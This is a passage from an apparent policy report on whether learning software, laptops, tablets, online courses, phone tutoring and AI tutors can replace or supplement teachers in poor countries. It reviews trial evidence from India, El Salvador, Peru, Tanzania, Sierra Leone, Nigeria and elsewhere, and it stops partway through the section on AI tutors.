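School size is probably the best guide to whether the government could have hired subject teachers instead. The average television school had 76 pupils, so even six specialists would have meant one for every 13 pupils or so, and few finance ministries would pay for that. In small villages the realistic alternative was usually no school, at least for many years. There is more reason to suspect that the government could have hired teachers in towns. Among municipalities in the top fifth for service jobs, nearly 80% already had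 a standard school in 1980, and about 20% went on to gain many television schools. Between 1980 and 2000 the programme also shifted gradually from the most rural places towards poorer municipalities, including less rural ones, where the government could probably have found subject teachers more easily.

Mexico opened television schools in 1968 because too few qualified teachers would work in remote areas, and Borghesan and Vasey report that the shortage persists. They hope that the schools will eventually help to end it by educating future teachers in those areas. The census provides slight evidence of this, since people with access to many television schools were 0.7 percentage points more likely to work in education, from an average of about 4%. But they were no more likely to have finished upper secondary school, so few of those extra workers could have been qualified to teach a secondary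 subject.

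## Learning software in place of lessons and on top of them

Borghesan and Vasey had to infer from distances how much pupils learned in Mexico's television schools, because the pupils had not been randomly assigned. Researchers have tested learning software in randomized trials, and some of these come close to varying only whether pupils use the software instead of a lesson or in addition to it. Olsen and Thomas, among others, conclude that technology works when it supports teachers but not when it replaces them. A trial in Gujarat, in western India, fits that rule almost perfectly, but one in El Salvador does not.

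### The same software during and after school

In *Complement or Substitute?*, Linden (2008) tested maths software in 60 schools run by Gyan Shala, an Indian charity that teaches children from poor families for three hours a day in their first three grades. The teachers were local women who needed only a tenth-grade education, too little for a job in a government school. Gyan Shala gave them books, trained them to follow a script that divided the day into 15-minute blocks, and supervised them closely. When its third-graders answered the same test questions as public school pupils in nearby Vadodara, they beat even the fourth-graders in everything except copying. The families may have differed, so this doesn't prove the schools were better, but the children were clearly learning.

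Each classroom in the trial got four old donated computers. The software split every screen in two so eight children could practise at once, one of each pair using the mouse and the other the keyboard. The exercises roughly followed that day's maths lesson. The teacher only had to switch the computers on and send each group over in turn.

Gyan Shala meant the children to practise outside school hours. In the first year, however, the local administrators decided to run the software during the school day, so a planned supplement replaced about a third of the children's lesson time. The next year, in two other areas, children came to the computers before or after school as intended. Linden drew lots among the schools in both years, with these results:

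- During school, the software lowered maths scores by 0.57 SD, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 28th. Weak and strong pupils lost about equally.
- Outside school hours, it raised them by 0.28 SD. The weakest and the older pupils gained most, between 0.4 and 0.69 SD.

The loss is more certain than the 0.28 gain, which could be due to chance under the more cautious of Linden's two statistical methods. Linden also did not assign schools to one version or the other. The two versions ran in different places and years, and the in-school version lasted only half a school year.

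If the software raised scores by 0.28 SD by itself and replacing lessons with it lowered them by 0.57 SD, the lost lessons would have had to raise scores by 0.85 SD. That is a very large gain from a third of a three-hour day over half a year. Linden considers the loss plausible because other maths software had raised scores by 0.47 SD in only two hours a week. It seems at least as likely that sending children off in groups of eight disrupted a timetable scripted in 15-minute blocks, and that this caused part of the loss.

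That other software ran in Vadodara's municipal schools, whose pupils had done worse than Gyan Shala's. Fourth-graders there played maths games covering the first three grades, and their scores rose by 0.37 SD in the first year (Linden, Banerjee and Duflo, 2003, *Computer-Assisted Learning*), even though one of the two weekly hours replaced lessons. One obvious reason is that the schools were weaker. The programme also took only an hour a week from lessons, compared with an hour a day at Gyan Shala. Its games went back over material the children had missed, whereas Gyan Shala's software repeated what the teacher was already teaching well.

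### Videos for teachers and tablets for pupils

*Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials in Pakistani middle schools that gave teachers different roles. In one, ordinary maths and science lessons included short videos by expert teachers. After four months, these pupils scored 0.3 SD higher than the comparison group, which had itself progressed by about 0.5 SD. In the other, pupils got similar material on personal tablets, and their scores fell by 0.4 SD.

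Unlike American Samoa's broadcasts, the videos worked through the teacher. Attendance rose among both teachers and pupils, which may explain part of the gain in scores. The American Economic Association's *eLearn Classrooms* (2022) calls the approach inexpensive.

It is less clear what the tablets show about replacement, because the pupils who got them kept their teachers. The tablets presumably competed with lessons or homework for the pupils' attention, as any bad supplement can. Giving pupils a device and leaving them to it has a poor record generally. Rodriguez-Segura (2021), in *Educational technology in developing countries*, reviewed 81 studies from 36 countries and found that access to technology does not raise learning by itself. But the review also found that software pupils work through themselves was among the most effective kinds, which counts against the view that software must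 go through a teacher.

### Ninety extra minutes in Delhi

The best-known software of that kind in India is probably Mindspark, which starts each pupil with a diagnostic test and then adjusts every exercise to the pupil's latest answers. Its developers interview children who make common mistakes and write feedback for each mistake. For *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2016) recruited 619 pupils from government secondary schools in Delhi and used a lottery to give about half of them a free place at a Mindspark centre outside school hours. Pupils could come for 90 minutes a day, six days a week, spending half of each session on the software and half in a group of 12 to 15 with an assistant.

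After four and a half months, the lottery winners were 0.36 SD ahead of the losers in maths and 0.22 SD ahead in Hindi, although on average they had attended only 58% of the sessions. They had made about twice as much progress in maths.

The average sixth-grader in the study was already two and a half years behind the curriculum in maths, and the average ninth-grader four and a half. Muralidharan and colleagues could detect no progress over the period among the weakest third of the pupils who did not win a place. If those children learned nothing measurable from their maths lessons, replacing a lesson with an hour of decent software would not have measurably set them back.

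But the trial kept all existing lessons and compared 90 extra minutes a day with no extra minutes, and an ordinary tutor might have achieved as much in the same time. The centres also had human assistants, whom parents had asked for. They helped with homework and often got to know the children well enough to keep them coming. The assistants needed no particular level of schooling and earned the legal minimum wage, so in this report's terms they were monitors.

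### Equal hours in El Salvador

Büchel, Jakob and colleagues (2021), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software*, compared software directly with a teacher in Morazán, a poor rural district of El Salvador. The median sixth-grader there did worse on questions from the first two grades than the lowest-scoring Swiss third-grader tested. In 29 primary schools, they randomly assigned classes to a comparison group or to one of three kinds of extra maths lesson, held for 90 minutes twice a week for six months. The extra lessons almost doubled the children's time on maths.

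One group had a certified teacher and no software. Another had free Khan Academy videos and exercises, with one laptop per child and a supervisor who had no teaching qualification and was told not to help with the maths. The third had the same software and a certified teacher. All the children worked at roughly their own level, so the teachers without software were doing more than lecturing. The table gives each group's gains over classes in schools outside the programme.

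| Extra lessons | All pupils | Pupils in a class of 27 | Pupils who started well ahead | Cost per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no software | +0.15 SD | −0.01 SD | +0.05 SD | $44 |
| Software and supervisor | +0.21 SD | +0.17 SD | +0.20 SD | $43 |
| Software and teacher | +0.24 SD | +0.14 SD | +0.20 SD | $56 |

The gaps in the first column are small. If a teacher and the supervised software were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that software with a teacher works better than a teacher alone is a little stronger. Teachers fell behind mainly in large classes, with stronger pupils, and in grades 5 and 6, while the software did about equally well with most groups. The software taught arithmetic better than geometry, perhaps because it can't give children physical tools such as rulers.

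In the middle row, software and a supervisor replaced the teacher, and the children learned at least as much. The replacement saved almost nothing, though. Pay was about $11 lower per child with a supervisor, but computers and other costs added about $10.

Two of the researchers are unpaid officers of the charity, which is one reason to be careful with the estimates. Another is that classes given no extra lessons in the same schools also scored 0.14 SD above the outside schools. Büchel and colleagues attribute this mostly to children learning from friends in the software classes. If pupils in those schools instead tried harder on the final test, the gains from software would shrink by about half and the gain from a teacher alone would nearly vanish. Software would then look better relative to a teacher, but both would look less effective.

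### What the Salvadoran teachers knew

After the trial, the researchers gave the teachers a test of primary school maths. The contract teachers hired by the charity, who all had university degrees and teaching credentials, answered 75% of the second- and third-grade questions and 54% of the sixth-grade questions correctly. A representative sample of the district's regular maths teachers scored 56% and 30%. Only 14% of the regular teachers reached the 80% that the World Bank recommends as a minimum. About two-thirds of them named training as one of the most promising ways to improve education, so many probably knew that teachers' preparation was a problem.

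This closely fits the trial's results. Extra lessons with a teacher added about a normal school year's progress in grades 3 and 4 but almost none in grades 5 and 6, where the teachers themselves did not know the material well enough.

Büchel and colleagues also worked out how good a teacher would have to be to match the supervised software. The software was ahead by 0.063 SD. Pupils gain about 0.09 SD more when their teacher's maths score is one standard deviation higher, so the teacher would have to be

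0.063 / 0.09 = 0.7 standard deviations

above the average contract teacher. That means answering 88% of the questions correctly, a score that about one regular teacher in eleven would reach. The 0.09 is a correlation, and the 0.063 is uncertain, so the 88% is only a rough guide. It is still a much higher bar than most children's teachers in Morazán could clear.

Adding a teacher to the software raised scores by only 0.02 SD, but this does not prove that teachers are redundant once the software is good enough. These teachers had trouble with sixth-grade maths, and the trial could not have ruled out a benefit of about 0.1 SD, half the software's effect. Nobody tested the software with teachers who scored 95%, so a ministry with good teachers does not know from this trial whether its teachers would add more.

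### The displaced lesson decides

Suppose that a term of software lessons raises scores by s, and that the lessons they might displace raise scores by t. If pupils use the software on top of their lessons, they gain s. If they use it in place of them, the change is s − t. The supplement helps whenever the software teaches anything at all, so a successful after-school trial is no evidence about replacement in either direction. Replacement helps only when s is larger than t. If teachers cancel a share c of their lessons, the condition becomes

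s > (1 − c) × t

because pupils lose nothing when software takes the place of a lesson that was not going to happen.

In Morazán, s was 0.21 and t was 0.15 for the contract teachers, so replacing their lessons with software gained 0.06. Monitors who visited the regular schools found that about a quarter of lessons did not take place. If regular teachers taught as well as the contract teachers but cancelled that many lessons, the gain from replacing them would be 0.21 − 0.75 × 0.15, or about 0.10. In Gujarat, t was far larger than s, so the same swap caused a large loss.

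The rule that supplements work and replacement fails is half right. Good supplements usually work, though the Pakistani tablets show that s can be negative. Whether replacement fails depends on the lesson it displaces, as economists predict for machines in general. Büchel and colleagues mention smaller-scale evidence for this from a trial in Russian primary schools, where software homework beat ordinary homework, but only in low doses. Those pupils already had a working teacher, and the software displaced the least valuable part of the teaching.

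The sharper rule is hard to use because ministries do not know t. They do know which teachers have certificates, but in these two trials, using certificates to decide where to put the software would have led a ministry to choose Gujarat over El Salvador, which was the wrong choice. Gyan Shala's teachers in Gujarat had a tenth-grade education, yet software could not match their lessons. In El Salvador, free software with an unqualified supervisor did at least as well as contract teachers with degrees.

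The value of 0.15 could also understate what regular lessons are worth, even from weaker teachers. It comes from extra lessons held before or after the school day, and a second hour of maths in a day probably teaches less than the first. Büchel and colleagues expect the opposite, that software would have a larger advantage in regular classes because the regular teachers know less. Only a trial that took regular lessons away from ordinary Salvadoran schools could settle this, and few parents would agree to let their children take part.

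### Short trials in selected schools

Only the trials in Vadodara and after school in Gujarat lasted a whole school year. The others ran for four to six months, long enough to measure a gain but not to see whether pupils keep it or stay interested. Attendance at the extra lessons in El Salvador fell from 65% to 55% over the six months. Boredom may not explain the drop, because some children had no afternoon bus and a dangerous walk home, and others had work to do for their families. But optional lessons lose pupils more easily than compulsory ones, and better software would have done little for the children who stayed away.

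Supervision was also unusually good. The charity's staff made about 1,000 unannounced visits to schools during the trial, and neither teachers nor supervisors were paid for lessons they cancelled. A government that replaced teachers with the same laptops would have to keep them working and the supervisors honest without the charity's help. Mexico's ministry did not always manage to keep its television sets working.

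The trial did not include the schools with the worst shortages. Morazán has 302 primary schools, and Büchel and colleagues had to exclude 221 because they were too small for a separate class in each grade. They excluded others because of gangs, bad roads or a lack of electricity, which left 57. In many of the excluded schools, one teacher probably takes several grades at once. There, t may be very low, which would make the case for software strong, but the practical obstacles are also large, and the trial has no data on either.

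None of the researchers tracked staffing, because a six-month trial gives an employer little reason to change its hiring plans. In El Salvador, however, schools were already under pressure to find more staff. The education ministry had told them to extend teaching from half a day to a full day, partly to keep children away from gangs, but most had not done so because they could not pay for more teachers. An extra lesson with software and a supervisor costs about the same per child as one with a teacher, but supervisors are far easier to find than people who can pass a sixth-grade maths test. If the ministry used such lessons to fill the longer day, existing teachers would keep their hours, but the new teaching posts it was supposed to create would not be created.

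## Laptops, tablets and online courses given out without a teacher

The supervisors in the Salvadoran software trial did not teach, but they had to come twice a week and keep a roomful of children working. Other programmes have tried to do without supervisors by handing out laptops, building computers into walls, giving tablets to villages without schools or putting university lectures online, and relying on curiosity to keep people learning. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, governments had to do something similar at a few weeks' notice.

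Weak results in such programmes can have quite different causes. Some pupils never get the machine, or have no electricity or signal. Others have it but soon stop using it, because nobody notices when they do. The material may also be too hard, too easy or unrelated to what the pupils need. A rough formula helps to keep these apart:

average gain = access × use × fit

Here access is the share of pupils who can reach the material, use is the share of the planned work that those pupils do, and fit is the gain, in SD, from doing all of it. Suppose 60% of pupils have access, they do a quarter of the work, and the full course would teach 0.4 SD. The average gain is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.06 SD, which is too small for most trials to detect. Giving every pupil access would raise it only to 0.10. Getting the pupils who already have access to do three-quarters of the work would raise it to 0.18. The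 formula is crude, because the pupils who work hardest are often those who would gain most. But it shows why a low average gain is weak evidence about the software unless someone also measured who used it.

### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, launched One Laptop per Child in 2005, promising a sturdy $100 laptop for every child in poor countries. Each child would own the machine and learn by exploring it. In 2011 Negroponte proposed dropping tablets by helicopter on villages without schools, then returning a year later to see whether the children could read. The World Bank's *Two visions for EdTech* reports that the project shipped millions of laptops, but not the hundreds of millions its founders had imagined.

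Peru bought the most, about 902,000. They cost around $200 each, when the country was spending $461 a year on each primary pupil (in 2015 dollars). Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, followed 531 rural primary schools, small enough for teachers to take several grades at once. A lottery had chosen 296 of them to get a laptop for every pupil from 2009. The laptops came with 39 programs and about 200 e-books but no internet connection, and teachers were supposed to attend a 40-hour training course. The other 235 schools had almost no such laptops until 2011. The researchers' *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026) summarises ten years of results:

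- Second-grade test scores did not improve in any lasting way between 2009 and 2016. The trial can rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD.
- The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point, from about 87%.
- About 2 percentage points fewer pupils finished primary school on time, though this could be chance, and just as many finished eventually.
- Pupils became much better at using the laptop itself, by about 0.4 SD. They improved only slightly on ordinary computers and not at all on the internet.

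The chosen schools had nearly one laptop per pupil within a year, so access was not the main problem. The comparison schools later got some laptops, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, but the results look the same for the early years, when the gap in laptops was wide.

The problem was that teachers and pupils made little use of the laptops. When Cueto and colleagues surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013, teachers with the laptops reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours in comparison schools. Only about a fifth of pupils took the laptops home, although the rules allowed it, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025). The trial therefore mostly measured the effect of owning a laptop, and provides little evidence about what an hour a day of good exercises on it would have done.

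The laptops had few such exercises. Their programs included paint, chat, Tetris, Sudoku and sections of Wikipedia, but none of these assessed what a child could do and taught from that level. In 2009 only 14% of Peruvian second-graders met the national standard in mathematics, so many of these children needed help with basic arithmetic. Pupils with laptops were 14 percentage points more likely to use them for entertainment, mostly in poorer households. This may be related to the slower promotion, but the evidence of any harm is weak.

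The long follow-up was partly a test of whether teachers needed a few years to learn how to use the machines, and later groups of second-graders did no better than earlier ones. Results for school internet connections in Peru are more encouraging. Another study, which did not use a lottery, found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. Cueto and colleagues could not tell whether the internet or the study's method explained the difference.

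The researchers found no evidence that the programme replaced teachers. Both groups of schools had the same number of pupils per teacher, so the laptops were an added expense, and a large one at $200 each. By 2014, enough laptops had broken or gone missing that the number per pupil had started to fall.

### Computers in a wall

In 1999 Sugata Mitra's team at NIIT, an Indian computer training company, set a computer with an internet connection into a wall next to a New Delhi slum and left it there. Within days children were using it to browse, play games and paint pictures, with no instruction. The team called the method "minimally invasive education", and most people called it the Hole in the Wall.

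Mitra, Dangwal and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of computing literacy on shared public computers*, studied children using such computers at 17 sites in rural India. At nearly every site they picked 15 children at random and tested them regularly for nine months. They concluded that groups of children can learn to use computers "irrespective of who or where they are", that they learn as well as they would in a classroom and for much less money, and that this suggested a new way of teaching where schools or teachers are absent or ineffective.

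The test was a sheet of 77 icons from Microsoft Windows and Office, and the children had to say what each one did. A marker then judged whether each answer was close enough. Office staff, students and others who used computers competently averaged 49% on it, and one of them scored 7%. Icon scores agreed closely with scores on a practical computer test, but only 18 young adults on an IT course took both. For the classroom comparison, the team followed 35 sixth-graders at one Delhi school and 27 diploma students for five months. Sensibly, Mitra and colleagues also tested 250 other regular users only once, at the end, in case the first group was simply getting used to the test.

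Even if the icon test is sound, it doesn't support the conclusion about schools. Computer skills are unusually easy to learn without a teacher, because the machine responds to every click and other children can show you what to do. Fractions are harder to learn this way. Mitra told The Christian Science Monitor, in *A 'hole in the wall' helps educate India*, that kiosk users had passed a government board examination with no other help. This was probably the computer science examination that Inamdar (2004) used with 103 eighth-graders from three villages in *Computer skills development by children using 'hole in the wall' facilities*. Peru's pupils also learned to use the laptop and little else. Most children at the kiosks attended government schools, so whatever they learned there was in addition to lessons from a teacher.

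The kiosks stood in public places for anyone to use, but no adult was there to decide whose turn it was, so the children decided. Boys usually took over, children who knew some English had an advantage, and at one site the others excluded children from a Dalit community, at the bottom of the caste order. These criticisms come from the World Bank article, and one of its two writers, Frank van Cappelle, had earlier published research with Mitra. The article also credits the kiosks with the skills children learned from each other, but concludes that some adult guidance is necessary.

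### Tablets in Tanzanian villages

The Global Learning XPRIZE came closer to Negroponte's idea of dropping tablets from a helicopter. It offered $10 million of Elon Musk's money for software that would let children "teach themselves basic reading, writing, and arithmetic within 15 months". About 200 teams entered, and the five finalists tested their software with some 2,500 children in remote Tanzanian villages, most of whom had never been to school. The test ended in 2019, and two teams, onebillion and Kitkit School, shared the prize.

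In Education Next's *Taking Tablet Learning Global*, Michael Horn supported the experiment with the economists' argument that software only has to be better than having no teacher. Horn, who sits on the board of a charity that runs similar trials in Malawi, called the results a sign of both the difficulty and the promise. At the start, 7% of the children could read one word of Swahili, and by the end 30% could read full sentences. The share who could do at least one single-digit sum rose from 23% to 66%.

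These are large changes, but they compare the same children before and after, and children of nine to eleven learn some things in 15 months anyway. The organisers set aside villages without tablets for comparison (22 by one count, 30 according to Carnegie Mellon University's *What is the Global Learning XPRIZE?*), but the publicised figures leave them out. School may also explain part of the progress. Emily Musil Church, who ran the prize, told EdSurge (2019) that the finalists had halved both the share of children who could not read Swahili and the share who had never attended school, which was 74% at the start. If that is right, more than a third of the children went to school for the first time during the trial. The doctoral thesis *Predictors of foundational learning for out-of-school children in Tanzania with interactive apps* (Huntington, 2024) reports that 276 of the children, about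 one in nine, were attending school when the trial ended.

The children also had more human help than the word "themselves" suggests. XPRIZE installed solar charging stations and paid someone in each village, known as the Mama or Baba, to look after the tablets, but told them not to help with the learning. Drivers came every week to collect data and report faults. *Expert perspectives on how educational technology may support autonomous learning* (Huntington, Goulding and Pitchford, 2023) draws on accounts from 14 people involved in the competition. They said some Mamas did the job and went home, while others encouraged the children and helped them when they got stuck. One woman opened her shop, which was a table and a tent, so that children had somewhere to sit. Groups of eight- and nine-year-olds met under a tree and took turns with the tablets.

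Only a few of the 14 had spent time in the villages, and nobody recorded how much help the children got, so no one can say how much of the learning depended on it. But the 14 were senior XPRIZE staff, software developers and judges, who had an interest in crediting the tablets. Their agreement that children do not learn alone is therefore stronger evidence than the same statement from a teachers' union would be.

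One developer had assumed that children love to explore freely, but found that many were used to following instructions, and would give more direction next time. Another worried that children pick easy problems they know they will get right when no teacher pushes them. In the formula's terms, this is a failure of use that becomes a failure of fit, because the right material is on the tablet but the child avoids it. Some children also lost interest before the 15 months ended.

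Huntington found that features of the village predicted gains better than features of the child. The most important were social connections and isolation, such as the distance to a health centre. Better-connected villages may simply have had more people who could read. McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, whose software was a finalist, describe in *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries* (2020) how assumptions about electricity, internet and technical support proved wrong one after another.

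I would not call this self-teaching, and a fairer description is that one paid adult without teaching duties looked after about 18 tablets.

That adult was close to being a monitor, though the organisers had told them not to act like one. For a child with no school, the arrangement was still very probably better than nothing.

### Online courses for anyone with a connection

The promoters of MOOCs hoped to bring university teaching to people who had none. The first courses on edX, which Harvard and MIT founded in 2012, drew 370,000 registrations, and The New York Times called 2012 the year of the MOOC. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of edX's rival Coursera, spoke of a "blue ocean strategy" of finding new customers among people higher education had never reached.

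In January 2013, San Jose State University in California and the company Udacity began offering online courses in remedial maths, college algebra and elementary statistics for credit, at $150 each, to the university's own students and to people from outside it. The project included human mentoring and guided discussion between students, according to San Jose State University's *NSF TUES Grant Project Lessons Learned*. In the spring, 83% of students stayed to the end but only 20% to 44% passed, and the university suspended the courses that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013).

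The summer results looked much better. *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (Waters, 2013) reports that in two of the three courses a larger share of students earned a C or better than on campus, but the share who stayed had dropped to 60%. The university had made it easier to withdraw, which can raise a pass rate by itself. If 100 students enrol, 83 stay and 30 pass, the pass rate among those who stayed is 36%. If 60 stay and the same 30 pass, it is 50%. The blog e-Literate also pointed out that the summer courses had attracted different, largely better prepared students. In remedial maths, the course for those who most needed a teacher, the pass rate rose only from 23.8% to 29.8%.

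Laraway, Bathurst and colleagues compared the Udacity courses in statistics and psychology with classroom versions and with online versions that the university had redesigned. The redesigned courses had pass rates similar to the classroom's, while the first Udacity courses did worse than both, so online teaching itself was not the problem. According to EdSurge's (2013) summary of the official study, students who passed tended to be enrolled at the university already, to attempt more problems and to ask for help online. Attempting more problems is partly a sign of motivation, so this doesn't prove that pushing the other students to do more would have helped them pass.

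Outside the universities, most people who signed up made little progress. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed 12.67 million registrations for Harvard and MIT courses over six years. Just over half of registrants never opened the course. The table, whose groups overlap, shows what happened in 2017–18 to those who did.

| Enrolments in 2017–18 | Number | Finished | Share |
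|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3% |
| Said in a survey that they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15% |
| Paid for the certificate track | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46% |

All of these learners had an internet connection and the same lectures, so the differences between them come from how they used the courses. Paying may have kept some of them going, but people who pay are also more determined to begin with. Completion rates were no higher at the end of the six years than at the start, despite substantial investment in the courses.

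In 2017–18 the least developed countries accounted for 3% of registrations and earned 298 certificates, while the most developed countries earned 14,341. In the first year, registrations from the least developed countries had been more likely to lead to a certificate, at 6.3% compared with 5.2% for the most developed. By 2017–18 the rates had fallen to 0.5% and 1.5%. One likely reason is that edX had stopped giving free certificates by then.

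By October 2018 all the main providers had turned to selling online master's degrees with universities, such as a $22,000 business degree from Illinois. These degrees cost a half or a quarter as much as typical American online degrees, mostly because they have larger classes, more automatic marking and less contact with instructors. Automation reduced the staff needed per student here, but the students were professionals who already had degrees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente warn that poorer students need advisers and tutors, and that paying for them may make the teaching cost as much as it does on campus.

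Some online courses also had local, in-person support. *For Best Results, Pair MOOCs With In-Person Support* (Goldberg and Ladd, 2019) describes Goldberg's online entrepreneurship course, which drew nearly 37,000 people in its first two rounds. Only 8% watched the videos from every module. Yvette Mazariegos, a business owner in Belize, watched each video alone and then again at a local university, at a screening organised by the US embassy, and found the discussion with other owners very helpful. About 37% of those who finished had met local entrepreneurs as part of the coursework. But more than half of those enrolled had a master's degree or a doctorate, and nobody assigned the screenings at random, so the course is weak evidence for what a facilitator could do for people with little schooling.

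### When the schools closed

School closures in 2020 and 2021 affected about 1.6 billion pupils. Governments put lessons on television, radio and websites, usually without assigning an adult to any particular child. UNICEF estimated in August 2020 that these lessons could not reach at least 463 million schoolchildren, almost a third of the total. Radio broadcasts did not solve the problem because few of the poorest households own a radio. UNESCO's *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* (2023) argued that governments had relied too much on connected technology and had widened the gap between rich and poor pupils.

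Several governments responded by buying devices. The Dominican Republic gave 1.5 million to pupils and teachers, Kenya gave out 1.2 million tablets, and Peru gave out a million, a decade after its laptop programme. Devices help with access, but studies in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands, reviewed by Huntington, suggest that pupils learned 60 to 80% of what schools expected even with good equipment at home. Test scores in Australia and Uruguay held steady. Families were also dealing with illness and lost income, so these figures cannot show how much of the loss came from the missing teacher.

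Recorded phone lessons produced large gains in Bangladesh. In a trial with 1,700 primary pupils, children who listened to 60 automated lessons over 15 weeks finished 0.56 SD ahead of the comparison group in maths and more than 0.6 SD ahead in English and Bangla. The weakest children from poor families gained most. The trial suggests that children can learn without a live teacher, but a phone at home usually belongs to a parent, who may have sat with the child, and the alternative was a closed school. Results were mixed across ten simple remote programmes in poorer countries.

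In a randomised trial in Botswana, Noam Angrist, Peter Bergman and Moitshepi Matsheng tested whether calls from an instructor added anything to maths problems sent by text. Some families received only a weekly text, and others also received a call of about 20 minutes, in which the instructor went through the problems with parent and child. The texts alone had no clear effect, while the texts and calls together raised scores by 0.12 SD. Both groups had a phone and the same problems, so neither access nor the written material can explain the difference. The calls may have helped because they got families to sit down and work, or because the instructor explained things and noticed when a problem was too hard. The trial cannot fully separate these explanations. Angrist and colleagues later ran similar trials in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda, where phone tutoring raised scores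 by 0.30 to 0.35 SD on average. In the trials that compared government teachers with instructors from charities, the two groups did about equally well.

Phone tutoring needs far fewer people than a school does, but it gives each child far less teaching. A tutor who spends 30 hours a week on the phone can give 90 children, perhaps two crowded village classes, a 20-minute call each. Someone still has to hire and pay that tutor, and check that the calls take place.

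## AI tutors in poor schools: what trials and national programmes show

Generative AI replies to whatever a pupil types, so it can do some of what phone tutors did in Botswana, such as explaining a sum again when a child had not followed. Text messages could not do this. This ability to respond is the main reason to think that AI will depart from the pattern of radio, television and older software. The argument depends on two claims, that AI tutors teach more than the earlier machines and that they can do so without a teacher. Trials in poor countries have partly tested the first claim but have hardly tested the second, on which staffing depends.

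The research is new. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could show cause and effect by November 2026, up from 20 in March. The table describes five trials with school pupils.

| Place | AI tutor | What the humans did | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | The maths teacher led every lesson | Ordinary lessons in the same periods | +0.258 SD in maths |
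| Nigeria | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | A teacher opened and guided each session | No extra sessions | +0.23 SD in English |
| Ghana | Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp | Teachers went on giving normal lessons | Normal lessons only | +0.26 SD in maths |
| Turkey | GPT-4, in a plain and a guarded version | Teachers taught the topic before pupils practised | Practice without AI | Lower exam scores with the plain version |
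| UK | LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching | A tutor checked every message | A human tutor alone, or written hints | At least as good as the human tutor |

### Two maths lessons a week in Sierra Leone

Google and its partner Fab AI ran the Sierra Leone trial in 12 government-supported schools in late 2025 and described it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). A lottery within each school and grade gave half of the 48 classes Gemini for two of their four weekly maths periods. Teachers wrote the opening prompts in advance. In class, the teacher introduced the topic, and pupils then worked in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes. Afterwards the teacher led a discussion and summed up. Gemini ran only in its Guided Learning mode, which mostly replies with questions and hints.

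After eight weeks the Gemini classes were 0.258 SD ahead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Pupils used Gemini during existing lesson time, so this was a gain over the lessons it replaced, whereas the software gains in Gujarat and Delhi came from extra time after school. Many teachers taught both a Gemini class and an ordinary one, so differences between teachers are less likely to explain the result. This is the best evidence so far that generative AI can improve ordinary lessons in a poor country.

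Because the lottery involved only 48 classes, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, rather than the estimated 0.258. If Gemini had no effect, a gain that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Google was testing its own product, partly with Gates Foundation money, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

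Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), presents the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Dividing the 0.258 SD gain by those figures shows that a typical school year in poorer countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD. The gain looks large in years mainly because pupils there normally learn so little in a year.

The announcement also credits pupils who met the target of 12 hours with 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress, which rests on an estimated gain of 0.38 SD. To get that figure, the researchers in effect divided the average gain by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours:

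0.258 / 0.69 ≈ 0.37

The advertised figure is valid only if a pupil who stopped at 11 hours learned nothing from Gemini. The same trial also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, or 0.19 SD for 12 hours, which is half the advertised figure. The hourly estimate fits the overall result better, since the Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours, implying a gain of about 0.24 SD.

Stronger pupils gained more, by 0.195 SD for each extra SD in their starting maths score. If this holds across the whole range, a pupil one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD and a pupil one SD below gained 0.06 SD. Google's researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held weaker pupils back.

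EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, also stationed a field worker at each trial school to charge the devices, fix faults and report absent teachers and cancelled lessons. Each school had about two Gemini classes, so this added roughly one extra adult for every two classes. In the trial's registration, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) wrote that these workers would support teachers with lesson delivery every day. The published report describes a smaller role, in which they mostly stayed outside the classroom. Google has not tested the programme without field workers, as a ministry might run it.

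### Extra sessions in Nigeria and Ghana

The Nigerian trial took place in Edo State in June and July 2024. According to the World Bank, senior secondary pupils attended after-school sessions twice a week for six weeks. A teacher introduced a topic from the English curriculum and showed them how to question the AI. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that the pupils then took a pen-and-paper test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills.

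Pupils who spent six weeks with a chatbot finished 0.31 SD ahead on the whole test, the figure people usually repeat. But the test also covered knowledge of AI, where these pupils were bound to do better. Their gain in English alone was 0.23 SD. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the trial has the same weakness as the Delhi one.

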